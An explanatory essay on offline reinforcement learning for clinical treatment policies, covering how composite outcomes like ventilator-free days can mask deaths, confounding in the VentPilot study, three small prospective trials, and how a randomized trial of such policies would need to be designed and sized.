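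This composite measure combines survival with speed of recovery, and a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Here is a made-up comparison of two treatments:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 patients | 20 | 24 |
| Survivors' average time on the ventilator | 10 days | 8 days |
| Survivors' average ventilator-free days | 18 | 20 |
| Average ventilator-free days for all 100 | 14.4 | 15.2 |

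Treatment B has the better average but four more deaths. Scoring death as zero is a weaker penalty than it looks. Under treatment A, one extra death takes only 18 days off the group's total, and the remaining 79 survivors make up for it if each comes off the ventilator about five and a half hours sooner.

Some trials instead rank patients, placing every death below every survivor. The problem in the example remains. If every survivor matches the average for their treatment and we pick one patient at random from each group, B's patient does better 76% of the time and A's 19%. Readers need to see deaths and survivors' ventilator time separately.

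The same problem arises in training when the composite becomes the reward. An algorithm that maximized only average ventilator-free days would choose treatment B. In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2026) train a policy that controls six ventilator settings, compared with two or three in earlier work. They base the reward on both ventilator-free days and physiological targets, and they chose it with a method that balances several clinical objectives, which may prevent one from dominating the others.

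Disability scales measure how disabled patients are, which counts of deaths and ventilator days miss, but averaging the scores also lets improvements in some patients offset deaths in others. On the 0-to-6 scale that Rhee used for stroke, 5 is severe disability and 6 is death. Suppose a treatment moves 15 patients in every 100 from level 1 to level 0, and another 10 from level 5 to level 6. The average improves by 0.05 although 10 more patients have died. People disagree about whether life at level 5 is worse than death, but averaging applies one answer to everyone. Reporting how many patients end up at each level avoids this.

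Disability also takes more work to measure, because someone has to find the survivors months later. The hardest survivors to reach may be the most disabled, and in Rhee's records the patients without a three-month outcome had arrived with more severe strokes.

### What VentPilot's extra days mean

VentPilot is a recent system that recommends ventilator settings. It learned from recorded patients by offline reinforcement learning and also takes account of intensive-care doctors' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, discusses it in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The study, published in October 2026, covered 4,296 adults:

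| Group | Patients | Extra ventilator-free days when care resembled VentPilot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3,002 | not applicable |
| Validation at Seoul National University Hospital | 283 | 5.0 |
| Validation at Mayo Clinic | 1,011 | 3.1 |

The extra days come from a later comparison between patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations and patients whose care was further from them. Doctors chose all the settings, and none of these patients was treated with VentPilot. The researchers weighted the comparison to make the groups more alike, but weighting can balance only the differences that the hospital recorded.

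An unrecorded difference could produce the whole result. Suppose some patients have stiff lungs, the records don't show it, and the choice of settings makes no difference to anyone:

| | Care resembled the advice | Care differed from the advice | Ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs easy to ventilate | 75 patients | 25 patients | 20 each |
| Stiff lungs | 25 patients | 75 patients | 10 each |
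| Group average | 17.5 days | 12.5 days | |

The gap is 5.0 days, even though following the advice would not have helped any patient. Nonalgorithmic notes that agreement with an algorithm may be more common in patients who were easier to manage. The U-shaped plots of mortality against dose gap have the same weakness.

The size of the difference is also a reason for caution. Under treatment A in the earlier example, preventing all 20 deaths would add only 3.6 ventilator-free days per patient. A change in settings that added 5.0 days would have to shorten ventilation greatly, save many lives, or both, and the composite figure doesn't show which.

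VentPilot's developers also used FQE, which estimated a higher value for their policy than for the doctors' decisions. That estimate is in units of the study's reward, so it can't confirm the extra days. The developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation.

A study that collects new data can still use a main outcome that doesn't measure patients' health. The 2026 protocol *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* describes an international study of another system that recommends ventilator settings, in adults who need a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The study's main outcome is the share of time during which doctors' settings match the system's recommendations. Ventilator-free days are a secondary outcome. The researchers will also assess quality of life and psychological stress, with follow-up at 30 and 180 days.

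The study can show whether the system works on live data and how far its advice departs from what doctors do. It can't show that the system benefits patients, because it doesn't randomize them. Agreement with doctors is also an ambiguous measure of quality, because a system that copied them perfectly would change nothing, and a better system would sometimes have to disagree with them.

### The three tests on patients

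In the review of 50 offline studies from 2016 to 2026 by Frost and colleagues, only three studies included a prospective trial in people. The review may have missed others, but these three treated 36 patients between them:

| | Insulin for type 2 diabetes | Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | Bladder training after prostate surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Duration | 5 days | Sessions of 5–20 minutes at monthly visits | 3 months |
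| Compared with | The same patients on the first day | Standard stimulation in the same patients | The same patients before the programme |
| Policy trained to improve | Blood glucose | A brain signal and energy use | Mainly adherence and engagement |
| Main outcomes | Blood glucose | Energy use, the brain signal, hand movement, tremor, patient rating | App use, urination, leakage, symptom score |
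| Deaths an endpoint? | No | No | No |

None of the trials took place in intensive care, and none randomly assigned patients to a learned policy or to usual care.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an insulin-dosing system trained on data from 12,981 hospital patients. Its policy learns by training on a model that predicts a patient's glucose and by imitating doctors. Before the trial, the researchers compared the system's doses with those of 15 doctors, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

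In the trial, doctors adopted 90.2% of the policy's recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) on the first day to 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) on the last, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Glucose is the right measure for a feasibility test, but the result doesn't show that the policy beat ordinary care. The hospital had admitted these patients to improve their glucose control, so their glucose would probably have fallen if doctors had chosen the doses too.

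None of the 16 patients had a severe episode of low blood glucose, which is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be as high as 17% (one-sided 95% upper limit). The hospital records used to build the system also left out patients with acute illness or surgery, so its results provide little evidence about intensive care.

**Brain stimulation.** Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, tested the most interesting of the three policies for the question of reward and outcome. An implanted device sends electrical pulses into the brain to reduce symptoms such as tremor and slow movement. Standard devices use a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech. The learned policy adjusts the strength every two seconds. If a is the strength as a fraction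 of the standard setting, its reward is

r = −0.3a, if a brain signal linked to symptoms is below a threshold

r = −1 − 0.3a, otherwise

The reward subtracts 0.3 points for full stimulation that keeps the signal low, and 0.15 for half the strength with the same effect. Gao and colleagues left how the patient moves and feels out of the reward because they could measure those outcomes only once per session. They then used those outcomes to judge the policy.

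The policy and a smaller version of it used 20–55% less energy than standard stimulation. Most comparisons of the brain signal, hand speed, tremor and patient ratings showed no significant difference, and the researchers conclude that the treatment worked as well as standard stimulation. But with four patients and short sessions, a test can easily miss a real loss of benefit. To show that a treatment is no worse, researchers have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and rule out anything larger.

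This study also checked a retrospective evaluation against real patients. Gao and colleagues fitted a model to past sessions and used it to predict each policy's return, which included the patient outcomes at the end. They report that the model estimated and ranked the returns accurately. The conditions were unusually favourable because each patient came back month after month, and early sessions had used random stimulation strengths above a safe minimum, so the data covered many options. Doctors can allow such exploration when a poor setting causes a few minutes of discomfort, but not when it could kill the patient.

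In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an app that adjusts pelvic-floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. Its reward adds points for following the programme and using the app, and subtracts them for abrupt changes and for approaching safety limits. The reward could therefore be high for a man who did every exercise but still leaked. Fan and colleagues state that they did not design it to optimize long-term outcomes directly.

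The patients used the app 5.2 times a day on average. Over three months, the median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and the median leakage in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. Patients care about both outcomes, but men often regain control after this operation without an app. *Efficacy of a Modular App-Based Pelvic Floor Muscle Training Program*, which reports a randomized trial of a different exercise app, notes that full recovery can take up to 24 months. Without a control group, nobody can separate the app's effect from natural healing, and Fan and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

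In intensive care, almost all the evidence still comes from records and simulators. In *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja describe a policy for glucose control after heart surgery. In several phases of human validation, its advice was no less safe, accurate or acceptable than that of experienced doctors. Sabounchi and colleagues still regard the existing studies as a source of hypotheses and want prospective trials before anyone uses such systems in care.

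### What a decisive trial would randomize and count

A trial of a sepsis policy would compare usual care with care in which doctors see the policy's recommendations and can overrule them. It would measure the effect of showing doctors the advice rather than the effect of giving the recommended doses, so the result would depend on how doctors respond. *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 228 critical care physicians made decisions about six written cases. The physicians' decisions moved towards the AI's advice, but the quality of the decisions did not change significantly. The physicians found it easier to improve on poor advice when the system presented it directly, with fewer options.

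A trial needs many more patients when doctors follow only some of the policy's advice. Suppose following it fully would lower mortality from 20% to 18%, but partial use achieves only half that benefit. The trial then has to detect a fall from 20% to 19%, which takes about 25,000 patients per arm instead of 6,000. The analysis has to keep every patient in the arm to which the trial assigned them, because doctors may ignore the advice most often for the sickest patients, and dropping those patients could bias the comparison.

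The researchers also have to decide whether to randomize patients or whole intensive-care units. A doctor who sees the advice for one patient may start treating the next patient the same way, which would blur the difference between the arms. Randomizing units avoids this but needs more patients, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. The required number grows by a factor of

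1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per unit and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so 6,000 patients per arm become about 12,000.

The main outcome should be death from any cause within 90 days of randomization. That is long enough to include many patients who leave hospital and die soon afterwards, and it gives less credit for prolonging dying than a 28-day count. Alongside it, the trial should report:

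- survivors' disability and quality of life at six months, with the number of patients at each level
- survivors' time on a ventilator, separately from deaths
- the number of switches to comfort care in each arm and when they happened
- the doses patients received and how often doctors followed the advice

Such a trial would show whether one policy saves lives. To learn whether a higher return means fewer deaths, researchers need at least two policies that differ only in their reward, such as one trained on survival alone and one trained on survival with SOFA and lactate. They would publish each policy's estimated return and death rate before enrolling anyone, then randomize patients among the two policies and usual care. At 6,000 patients per arm, the trial would need 18,000, and more if it randomized whole units. If the two policies' death rates differed by less than 2 percentage points,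 even 18,000 might be too few to rank them.
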